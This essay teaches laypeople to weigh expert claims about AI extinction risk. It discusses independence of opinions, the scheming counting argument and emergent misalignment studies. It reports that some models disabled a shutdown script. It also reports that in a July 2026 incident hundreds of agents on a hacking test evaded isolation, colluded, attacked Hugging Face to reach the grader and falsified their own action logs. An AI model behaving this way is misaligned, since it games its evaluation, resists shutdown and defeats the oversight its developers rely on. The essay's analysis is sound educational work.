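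Donors can shape what an organisation looks for. Palisade Research is a non-profit that studies whether people can keep control of advanced AI models. In one of its experiments, some models disabled a script meant to shut them down, even after explicit instructions not to. Its appeal for support, *Help keep AI under human control*, lists the coverage that followed in *Nature*, the *Guardian* and several television networks, and quotes a congressman who cited the findings at a hearing. A reassuring result would probably not have received as much attention. Still, other researchers can rerun a shutdown experiment. Interests matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as an estimate of the chance of extinction.

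Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may habitually exaggerate to outsiders how well their evidence supports their findings. A layperson can't discover this by asking a second member of the field. The suspicion applies equally to alignment research and to machine learning as a whole, which has more money at stake.

### Do companies exaggerate the danger or play it down?

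On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on the first stage of training there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces one of his posts, which drew 24 million views within two days. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is "not a marketing stunt."

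Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, supported him, giving a figure of more than 10% within a decade. He also wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

Critics saw the warnings as advertising. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls them "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for imposing the story of extinction on the public. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes to "some cynics" the view that the leading companies want regulation because it would keep out new competitors. Coxon, by contrast, claims that executives tone down their language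 for the press and admit their fear in private.

If the warnings are marketing, we should expect them to come mainly through official channels, focus on how powerful the product is, and never do the company much harm. If companies instead play the danger down, we should expect their staff to sound more worried than their press releases, and their lobbyists to resist strict rules.

The idea that AI could cause human extinction predates the AI companies, though they could still exploit it. The L.A. Times traces the debate to online forums in the 1990s and reports that it was one reason people left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is poor marketing, and Anthropic's official reply was much more reassuring, citing "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Coxon also told the BBC that some employees are thinking of buying land because they fear instability,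 according to *Eski Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon BBC'ye konuştu*, a Turkish account of the interview. Such private plans wouldn't attract customers, but the evidence for them is Coxon's word about unnamed colleagues.

Lobbying is easier to check. TechCentral.ie quotes a Reuters report that the biggest AI companies want less regulation around the world, or want to help write it. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would require the government to prove an imminent risk in one particular court before it could halt the training of a model, and each order would expire after 45 days. States would lose the power to require safety plans or incident reports. Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to take jobs reducing AI risk, so he isn't neutral either, but other people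 can check his description against the text of the bill.

Marketing is therefore a poor explanation for the warnings from staff. It is a somewhat better explanation for those from company leaders, because a leader can sincerely give a general warning, enjoy the reputation it brings, and still resist any rule that would bind the company. Jones's stronger objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would kill everyone and few journalists pressed him for it.

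### Speaking against one's own interest

Suppose a reporter asks a factory manager whether her plant is dangerous. She says yes 20% of the time if it is and 1% of the time if it isn't, perhaps by mistake, so a yes favours danger by 20 to 1. A no is much weaker evidence, because she would say no 99% of the time if the plant were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous, which favours safety by only about 1.2 to 1. The owner of a rival plant might call hers dangerous 90% of the time if it is and 60% of the time if it isn't, so his claim favours danger by 1.5 to 1.

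Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, made a statement rather like the manager's admission, though he had a job to protect and not much to gain. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that, hours before Coxon resigned, Clark posted that he was asking himself for the first time if "things are moving too fast" and that he wasn't sure.

The rule can mislead a layperson who gets the speaker's interests wrong. Saying that AI is immensely powerful is not clearly against the interest of a company that sells it. Calling for the whole industry to slow down is not clearly against a leading company's interest either, since an industry-wide slowdown would hurt it less than stopping alone. When Dario Amodei made such a call on 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied that companies could just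 stop on their own, according to the Czech site smartmania.cz. People can also now make a career of criticizing AI companies. Coxon gave up a job, but a layperson can't assume that he lost more than he gained by resigning.

Even a statement that goes against the speaker's interests mainly shows that the speaker believes it. The factory manager knows her own plant, but nobody has inside knowledge of how a superintelligent system would behave, and sincere researchers can be wrong much more than 1% of the time. If a researcher would warn of a danger 20% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, a warning only doubles the odds that the danger is real.

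Large companies also have many employees. If each of 2,000 people had a 1-in-500 chance of resigning with a public warning even though the danger was negligible, we should expect four such resignations, and reporters would cover all of them.

### Insiders who worry and insiders who laugh

Later in September, Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda said he would leave DeepMind if he didn't think his work there directly reduced the danger.

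Palisade says its sample of interviewees is not representative. According to smartmania.cz, Palisade recruited people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had released 12 of its 22 recorded interviews. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, is also Palisade's executive director. The interviews are good evidence that several well-informed insiders are afraid, but we can't tell from them how many of the insiders' colleagues agree.

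Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers that they should definitely distrust what she says, because the laboratory pays her (Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* calls this the most honest answer in the series). But we can adjust for an expert's salary only once we know which way it biases their opinion. Phuong's salary makes her worry more credible if Google gains from calm customers, and less credible if Google gains from seeming to have built something awe-inspiring.

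Several people who have worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind told the BBC they doubt that AI will cause mass death. Some answered the new warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to the Albanian site Mesazhi. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated because he offered so little detail and evidence. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, said that people laughed partly because the idea was old. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there is no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths.

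Fraser's objection is compatible with Hubinger's estimate, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance doesn't think it inevitable. The sceptics have interests too. Meta would gain from light regulation, and Jain founded an AI safety company this year, which gives him a reason to stress practical dangers that a client could pay to reduce. The BBC's handful of interviews shows that the laboratories' staff disagree among themselves, but not how many hold each view.

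### When a second opinion adds nothing

Suppose that Mara accepts a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Her acceptance favours the claim by 4 to 1. Tom then accepts it too. Goldman shows that the value of his agreement depends on one comparison:

combined ratio = Mara's ratio × (chance that Tom agrees with her if the claim is true ÷ chance that he agrees with her if it is false)

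If Tom is as reliable as Mara and reached his opinion separately, he also agrees 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, and the combined ratio is 16 to 1. If he believes whatever she believes, he agrees with her 100% of the time in both cases, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1. His agreement adds nothing even if he goes along with her only 80% of the time, provided the rate is the same whether she is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

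Tom's agreement can add evidence even if he learned everything he knows from Mara, as long as he would sometimes catch her mistakes. If he looks for objections she never considered, and so agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right but only 45% when she is wrong, the combined ratio is 8 to 1. So a small group of people who check claims themselves can outweigh a large group of followers. In Goldman's example, creationists wouldn't become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

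Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, gives a qualified defence of judging by how many experts hold each view. He accepts that this is often a bad idea, but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general. He argues that the formal case for the principle depends on an illegitimate assumption.

It would be a mistake to dismiss people's agreement merely because they defer to the same expert. Suppose 20 doctors who need a heart specialist for themselves all choose the same one. None of them has examined your heart, and all would repeat her diagnosis of it, right or wrong. But doctors are fairly good judges of other doctors, so their choice is evidence that her diagnoses tend to be right. This is consistent with Goldman's arithmetic, since the doctors would be less likely to follow a specialist who was often wrong. Likewise, if capable researchers who have worked with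 Hinton for years defer to him about AI risk, their deference is some evidence that his judgment on it is reliable. It is weaker evidence if they chose him because he is famous or because they already agreed with him.

### How many opinions is a survey worth?

Most experts are neither fully independent nor pure copies of each other. A formula from statistics shows how quickly extra opinions lose their value when the experts' errors are related:

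effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of experts, and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Katja Grace's team analysed 1,580 responses in its latest survey. If r were 0.1, they would be worth

1,580 / (1 + 1,579 × 0.1) = 9.9

or about 10 independent opinions. Surveying four times as many people would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. With r at 0.5, the same 1,580 people would be worth about two opinions, and with r at 0.01 they would be worth 94. Twenty experts whose errors had a correlation of only 0.02 would be worth about 14, more than all 1,580 at 0.1.

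The formula treats each estimate as the truth plus an error. When we average many estimates, errors in different directions cancel, but shared errors remain. The effective number is the number of fully independent experts whose average would be equally accurate.

This relies on the strong assumptions that everyone's errors are typically the same size, that the errors of every pair of experts are equally correlated, and that we take the plain mean. Real experts come in clusters, so two members of one safety team probably share more errors with each other than with an economist in another country. It is also unclear what counts as an error in a probability for an event that happens once or never.

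Nobody knows r for AI risk. Measuring it would take many questions of the same kind with known answers. We can't infer it from the spread of answers in a survey, because if everyone read the same mistaken article and raised their estimate by five percentage points, the spread would stay the same. Agreement doesn't prove that r is high either, since experts who have all found the truth also agree. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters all underestimated the same four advances, which hints at shared errors about capability. But a shared error about test scores doesn't show how far people share errors about danger.

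### Signs of a shared source

A layperson who doesn't know the value of r can still check whether the experts rely on the same few texts or share employers, funders or friends, all of which would raise r.

Interests and professional ties are easy to find among the worried experts. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all worked at Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who backed their warning, wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, as Chivers notes. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and has since joined its board, though Patel introduces him in *Paul Christiano* (2026) as speaking as a private citizen. Four respected people supported the same warning within days, but they belong to one small professional circle. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic, and his former employer, Open Philanthropy, funded the eight-week argument between sceptics and worried specialists.

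Marks's remark about senior employees may have a similar explanation. Senior employees know more about what is coming, which would make their concern informative. But if worry about AI helped bring Anthropic's founders together, its longest-serving people were worried before they saw anything outsiders hadn't.

Sceptics also share sources. Optimists often point to disasters that never came, such as overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug, and say that people fix problems as they emerge. Twenty optimists who cite Y2K are all making the same argument. Superforecasters practise similar habits, such as starting from how often something has happened before, so they can all be wrong about something that has never happened. Employees of the same company hear the same jokes about doom from each other.

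Matching figures can also come from a shared source. Nanda's "at least 10%", Hubinger's "more than 10%", the lower end of Amodei's and Hinton's ranges, and the median of Grace's survey may not independently confirm each other. Ten percent is a round number that had already circulated for years, and people may choose it simply because they feel a risk is serious but not likely.

It helps to ask what each expert looked at that the others had not. If a security engineer who had never read the literature on AI risk became worried after studying the records of the attack on Hugging Face, that would add more evidence than the same worry from a tenth member of one safety team.

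### Deference cascades

Experts can converge on a mistake even if each of them behaves sensibly. Economists call this an information cascade, and Coady uses their work on it to explain what he thinks Goldman's principle gets right.

Suppose a hundred people take turns saying whether a danger is real. Each has one private piece of evidence, which is correct 70% of the time, and has heard the earlier answers. The first two say yes. The third has evidence for no, but she infers from their answers that both had evidence for yes, so she says yes too. Everyone after her is in the same position, so all hundred agree, but their agreement reflects the evidence of only two. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third person is in the position the first was in.

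The first two in a run are both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both right 49% of the time, so the chance that the whole group ends up wrong is

9 / (9 + 49) = 15.5%

The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer stays at 15.5% however many people join. If 100 people instead each reported their private evidence and then voted, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes.

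At a conference or in an online forum, researchers can influence each other's estimates one after another. Someone whose own estimate of the risk is 2% hears that thoughtful friends say 10%, and moves to 7%. The next person hears 7% and 10%. Each revised estimate may be more accurate than the original, but a layperson who averages the revised estimates counts the most influential people's views more than once. It is better to ask experts what they would think if they had never heard their colleagues' opinions, although few could answer with much confidence.

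After Coxon's post, several others at the leading laboratories gave warnings too. They may have been swayed by one another, or they may have held the same opinion for years and felt safe to voice it once someone else had. The two can look the same from outside, but Coxon's account of private fears suggests the second. Aidan Clark published his doubts before Coxon's post, so the post didn't cause them, though recent events such as the Hugging Face attack could have prompted both men.

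### Agreement between people with opposed interests

Agreement among experts is more informative when some of them had an interest in disagreeing. If a claim suits one expert's interests and goes against another's, the first expert's interests can't explain why the second also accepts it.

A joint paper of 28 September 2026 comes closer to this than most statements about AI. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems may soon take over AI research. These systems could build better successors, which would speed up the research again and compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people do this work at the frontier today, and copies of AI systems could add the equivalent of millions more. In some models the paper cites, progress would become ten times faster within 18 months of full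 automation, so a year's advance would take about five weeks.

Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) counts 22 authors, all writing in a personal capacity. They include the academics Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economist Anton Korinek, and senior figures from four competing companies: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dawn Song of Meta.

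They want auditors inside those companies, compulsory reports on how much research AI is doing, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, and a way to shut down dangerous experiments. These measures would cost the companies money and restrict what they can do. A wish to advertise doesn't easily explain why company scientists would ask for this, and it doesn't explain why Greaves or Korinek would, since they have no AI products to sell.

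The paper probably represents fewer than 22 independent opinions, because people discuss a joint paper until everyone can sign it, and those who disagree don't sign. Hinton and Bengio had given similar warnings for years, so a layperson learns little from seeing their names again. Some of the main evidence comes from AI companies, and a philosopher who relies on it hasn't checked it independently. Anthropic, for example, reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

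The companies compete for customers, but their interests also overlap, because all of them gain if people think AI is about to become enormously powerful. And a personal signature doesn't commit the signer's employer. Jack Clark, for example, co-founded the company whose draft bill, according to Wiblin, would make it very hard for the government to stop a dangerous training run.

The paper also takes a fairly modest position. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), it describes an intelligence explosion as possible, calls on governments to prepare for it, and accepts that limited hardware, work that resists automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent it. A layperson can reasonably take the paper as good evidence that the possibility deserves preparation. It helps much less in choosing between a 1% and a 10% chance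 of extinction, and LeCun's signature would have added more to it than ten more safety researchers' signatures.

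## Working through one disputed mechanism in how AI systems learn

Even a careful count of independent signatures doesn't show whether the signers' reasons are good. On some disputed points, though, laypeople can follow much of the reasoning themselves. The claim that training may produce scheming is a good one to practise on because much of the worry about AI depends on it, the main argument for it is only a few lines long, and people who have studied that argument closely reach very different conclusions.

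If a system behaves well only because that serves other aims, good test results are weak evidence that it is safe. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, counts a system as scheming only if it behaves well in order to gain power later. He considers a model that is somewhat more capable than people, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained in the usual two stages, the second on long and varied tasks. He puts the chance that such a model would be scheming at about 25%. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance of scheming arising on its own at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

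Only Carlsmith's figure assumes that the model has goals and understands its situation, which may explain part of the gap. But most of the gap seems to come from a disagreement about whether counting possibilities can show what training will produce.

### The counting argument

Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of activity that each round of training scores. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that would do well:

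- one that wants gold coins in the episode, as the developers intended;
- one that wants something else that nearly always comes with the coins;
- one that wants the reward itself;
- a schemer, which has some longer-term aim, such as the largest possible number of paperclips, and collects coins because doing well in training will help it gain power later.

A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific aim to score well, because it has to want the coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward. A schemer can have almost any long-term aim, because wanting paperclips, staples or happiness would give it the same reason to collect coins now. So there are far more possible schemers than non-schemers that score well, and if nothing else favours either, training will probably produce a schemer.

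This assumes that playing along protects the model's aims. Carlsmith points out that it may not, because training could keep changing those aims while the model plays along.

He calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, but factories build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. To show how little a huge count may matter, he supposes that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like aims (about a million million million million million) for each non-schemer-like aim that scores well. If each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, 100 extra steps would overcome those odds. A very large training run may take more than a million steps, though he has that figure only from an informal conversation.

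He finds a version he calls the hazy counting argument more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He compares it to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the numbers hardly matter. If we know nothing about his tastes, they seem to matter a little, but it's hard to say how much.

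Carlsmith describes this argument as "unprincipled and informal". In a footnote, he also worries that scheming may strike him as plausible mainly because the people around him take it seriously. Part of his 25% may therefore be deference to the same people whose opinions a layperson wanted to check.

### The same count applied to ordinary learning

Belrose and Pope respond by parodying the argument. A network that has learned its training examples could do anything on new ones, and there are far more ways to get the new ones wrong than right. By the same reasoning, training should produce networks that memorise their examples and fail on everything else, which researchers call overfitting. Before the rise of today's methods, many specialists did expect very large networks to overfit, but they were mostly wrong.

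A small case shows how badly the count fails. Take rules that assign yes or no to every string of ten 0s and 1s. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Now show a network the right answers for 512 of the strings. The other 512 could each go either way, so

2⁵¹² ≈ 10¹⁵⁴

rules still fit everything the network has seen, and only one of them is completely right. If training chose among them with equal probability, each new answer would be a coin toss. The network would get about 256 of the 512 right and would practically never reach 90%. But if the true rule is simple, such as "yes if either of the first two digits is 1", networks often get nearly all of the new strings right.

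Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers taught a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of rules that fit all 992 examples is about 430 million digits long. The share of those rules that get even half of the new sums right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. The network still learned to add numbers it had not seen.

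Networks can represent bad rules, which fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately rewarding networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks still got almost every training example right but scored under 53% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad networks' parameters were usually quite close to those of the good network, so ordinary training could easily have ended up at a bad network instead.

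Belrose and Pope say both arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and the principle doesn't specify which division to use. Counting individual aims makes a schemer almost certain. Counting Carlsmith's four kinds of model gives a schemer one chance in four, though he doesn't derive his 25% this way. Dividing the future into "it schemes" and "it doesn't" gives one chance in two.

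They apply the same criticism to the hazy argument, since it also relies on the idea that a large number of "ways" to scheme is a reason for concern.

### Counting what the learning algorithm favours

Several readers of the essay replied that the parody counts the wrong things, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger was among those who defended a corrected count. Many settings of a network's parameters can carry out the same rule, and simpler functions, as one reader of Belrose and Pope put it, have more networks corresponding to them.

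Suppose that a network has 2,000 switches, and that training picks at random among all the settings that answer the 512 examples correctly. (Some researchers think that gradient descent behaves roughly like this, with "at random" replaced by the odds at the start of training.) If the simple rule needs only 50 switches in particular positions, the other 1,950 can be in any position, so 2¹⁹⁵⁰ settings carry out that rule. Memorising a whole table of answers takes 1,024 switches, one for each string, and leaves 976 free. Since 2⁵¹² tables fit the examples, all the tables together have

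2⁵¹² × 2⁹⁷⁶ = 2¹⁴⁸⁸

settings. The simple rule has 2⁴⁶² times as many, even though it is one rule against 2⁵¹². The numbers are invented, but they show that a count can predict successful learning if it counts settings instead of rules.

We can try the same kind of count on aims. Suppose that specifying one exact aim takes 30 switches, so each of the 2³⁰ possible aims has only one setting. A model with exactly the aim its developers intended needs all 30 switches in the right positions. A schemer's aim can be anything, so all 30 are free, but it also needs some extra switches in particular positions to work out that playing along will serve that aim.

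If this extra reasoning takes 20 switches, schemers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many settings as models with the intended aim. If it takes 40, models with the intended aim have 1,024 times as many as schemers. In this simplified picture, which group has more settings depends on whether the intended aim or the extra reasoning is harder to specify, and nobody has measured either.

Carlsmith thinks the intended aim may be easier to specify than it looks. A schemer needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward to play along convincingly. Once a model has those concepts, making them its aim may take very little more. He guesses that the burden of a schemer's extra reasoning is substantially larger than whatever it gains from having a simpler aim. This is his main technical reason for hope, though he still puts the probability of scheming at 25%.

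One reader of Belrose and Pope answers that anyone discussing very powerful AI has already assumed that the system can plan and deceive. On that assumption, the ability to scheme needs no extra switches. Scheming still takes computing time whenever the model acts, because the model must keep track of both the truth and its false story. The reader accepts that this counts against scheming, but thinks the effect may be very small.

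One can also answer the parody without arithmetic. Unlike a network that has only memorised its examples, a schemer has learned a general rule, because it pursues the same aim on old and new tasks. The success of ordinary learning therefore shows that training favours general rules, but not which one it will favour when several fit. To get from there to 0.1%, Belrose and Pope need evidence that training disfavours scheming in particular.

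*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a short 2026 post, describes the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, then "absent any strong reason to expect Ys", we should expect Xs. The conclusion therefore depends on whether we have such a reason. The parody shows that we have one for ordinary learning. For scheming, any such reason would have to come from the learning algorithm's inductive bias, the kinds of solution it tends to favour.

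### What researchers know about inductive bias

There is very good evidence that networks have a strong and mostly useful inductive bias. According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually do better on new examples than narrow ones and never do worse, although they can represent many more bad rules. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard and colleagues suggesting that networks tend to compute simple functions even before training starts, though he says he hasn't looked into it in depth.

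"Simple" doesn't always mean what a person would call simple. One known bias is towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. The rule "yes if the number of 1s is odd" takes only a few words to state, but its answer flips whenever any single digit changes, so this bias works against it. Carlsmith separates two meanings of "simple" that people often confuse, the length of a program that would do the same job as the network and the number of parameters the network uses to do it. He leaves open exactly how to measure the second.

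Belrose and Pope think the known biases make scheming less likely. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could get away with something, and networks tend not to make such jumps. It would also need long chains of if-then reasoning, and they regard today's networks as collections of shallower networks that would have difficulty with such chains.

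Both points are reasonable but brief, and the details were left for a later essay. Language models already respond sharply to small cues. For example, adding a single word can make a model answer in French. And a limit on how much reasoning fits into one pass through the network matters less now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they act.

One of the essay's readers describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that provides some evidence for each side. The researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, an unintended aim that fitted the training equally well. But moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Countless strange rules would have fitted the new episodes too, yet the agent didn't learn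 any of them. Another reader points out that this agent was nowhere near capable of scheming, so the test can't show what a model that understood it was in training would do.

Much of this evidence comes from small networks learning narrow tasks. It doesn't show what reinforcement learning on long tasks does to a capable language model's aims.

Belrose and Pope also question the idea that a model has a true aim. In their view, a model learns many habits that are triggered by particular situations, and people may then describe the result as a goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates surgical plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that, even with far more plans to choose from, the system would find ones that happen to confuse its own scoring, such as having staff clean the operating room forever, rather than start blackmailing administrators to prevent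 surgery.

If they are right, counting possible aims is a poor way to predict anything. But a pattern of habits can still amount to steady pursuit of a goal, as it does in a chess program. Carlsmith's 25% applies only to models that pursue goals coherently. How coherently future models will pursue goals is a separate question, but companies that train agents for long tasks have a commercial reason to want coherent ones.

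### What each side should expect to see

Counting expert opinions can't settle the matter, so the next step is to work out what each rival explanation predicts. At least three are worth separating, because the same bad behaviour often fits more than one.

| | Reward hacking | Scheming | Learned habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model misbehaves | When cheating raises its score | When it expects to gain in the long run and get away with it | When the situation resembles one in which it learned to misbehave |
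| What it tries to get | A high score on the task | Power or freedom that outlasts the task | Nothing in particular |
| When hiding its behaviour no longer raises its score | It stops hiding | It keeps hiding if that protects its plans | It carries on as before |

Deception alone doesn't show that a model is a schemer. Carlsmith stresses that a model that seeks only reward might also pretend to be well behaved, or even try to escape human control, if that would increase its reward.

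Good behaviour is also weak evidence of honesty. Suppose schemers pass a safety test 95% of the time and honest models pass it 99% of the time. A pass then favours honesty by only 1.04 to 1. A researcher who can partly read a model's internals might devise a test that only 40% of schemers pass, which would raise the ratio to about 2.5 to 1. So it helps to ask how likely a schemer would be to pass a test, as well as whether the model passed.

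Even fairly good evidence would leave the two sides far apart. An experiment that favoured scheming by 10 to 1 would raise a 25% credence to 77%, but a 0.1% credence only to 1%. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs evidence of about 1,000 to 1 to reach 50%, which is a reason to ask how they became so confident. Belrose and Pope's answer relies largely on rejecting other people's arguments.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

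In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described an effect called emergent misalignment. They further trained a finished language model on computer code with security holes. Afterwards, the model also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

This result concerns inductive bias. The narrow rule "write insecure code" was enough to fit the new examples, but training pushed the model towards broader behaviour that nobody had asked for or rewarded.

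Tan and colleagues then tried to remedy this by telling the model during the extra training that it was a "malicious, evil assistant". When they removed this instruction for the usual tests, the model gave fewer misaligned answers than a model trained on the same code without it, as if it had learned to behave badly only when told to be evil.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that this remedy works less well than it seemed. The experimenters gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same treatment, then tested it with various instructions, some harmless. The model again gave misaligned answers when told to be direct and honest, or to seek the truth. The experimenters compared it with GPT-4.1 before any extra training and with a version trained on secure code.

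The version trained on secure code never received the "evil" instruction, so this comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from the insecure code and how much from training under that instruction. A fourth version, trained on secure code with the instruction, would help separate them. The experimenters included the insecure code on purpose, so the result can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way.

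The result supports neither scheming nor reward hacking. The model could not raise any score by misbehaving in the tests, and nothing suggests that it behaved well in the usual tests as part of a plan. The simplest explanation is that the model came to associate bad behaviour with a certain kind of instruction. This fits Belrose and Pope's picture of habits that particular situations trigger.

But the result also makes their view less reassuring. They argue that training only has to produce systems that behave well in situations they are likely to encounter. A harmless instruction to be honest is one of those situations, and the usual tests made these models look safer than they were. Even if scheming never happens, a layperson who hears that a model passed its safety tests should therefore ask how closely the tests resembled real use.

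### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a different kind of evidence, because nobody set out to produce it. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises and examine about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both safety research organisations.

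The agents were taking a hacking test. Each had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and hand in a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task, and handing it in would have earned them a perfect score. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the proof. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked.

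Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
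| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents acted mainly to understand the scoring, and about 30% to find solutions or other agents' records. This is strong evidence of reward hacking, on a scale that few people had expected. It is also fairly good evidence against LeCun's description of the agents as only doing what people had asked. The agents often wrote that their actions were unintended, and one noted that "The user only authorizes target server". His description fits only if "what people asked" means "whatever earns a high score", which is the problem that worries people about reward hacking.

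Some of the findings look more like scheming. Two thirds of the agents wanted resources useful for many purposes, as instrumental convergence predicts. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, though the ones the investigators noticed were all small and obvious tests. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated grader. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary that shares the report's title, writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The agents also wrote down their intentions quite openly, which a careful schemer presumably would not do. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because reading agents' written reasoning works best for finding those that don't hide it.

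The agents' willingness to help each other is harder to explain. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the rest. A model that cared only about its own score wouldn't do this unless it had nothing to lose, and several of these agents did believe that they could no longer pass. But at least one had plenty of its budget left and let other agents persuade it. Carlsmith lists cooperation between AI systems among the things that could make scheming worthwhile, so the finding makes one of the conditions for scheming more believable. The agents' behavior could equally be a habit that the models picked up from human writing, in which people often make sacrifices for a team.

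The exact numbers may be unreliable. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, and they say the two most common main reasons were often hard to tell apart. They did their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that, according to Greenblatt, was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. What an agent writes may also differ from what drives its behaviour.

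The investigators' background makes their main finding more credible in one respect. According to Carlsmith, the word "schemers" comes from Cotra, so she had more reason than most people to recognise scheming if she saw it. Yet she and her colleagues mainly reported an effort to cheat on a test.

The report doesn't examine why training led to such agents. It shows what a learning algorithm produced in one case, but not which inductive bias was responsible or whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

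People who accept all of these findings still disagree about what they imply. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives a personal view much more alarmed than the joint report. Cotra had expected to find agents stealing answers. Compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, she writes, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company, and that another jump of this size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could give them a motive to try.

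One reader suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information became a useful way to do that. Cotra could accept this as a description of July, since she writes that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. She worries about what happens if later agents put the same effort into fooling people. Whether they will depends on how far a habit of fooling graders spreads, which we can't tell from the July transcripts. Emergent misalignment shows that bad habits can spread a long way, and the coin experiment shows that a little well-chosen training can sometimes correct them.

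### Questions to ask about any mechanism

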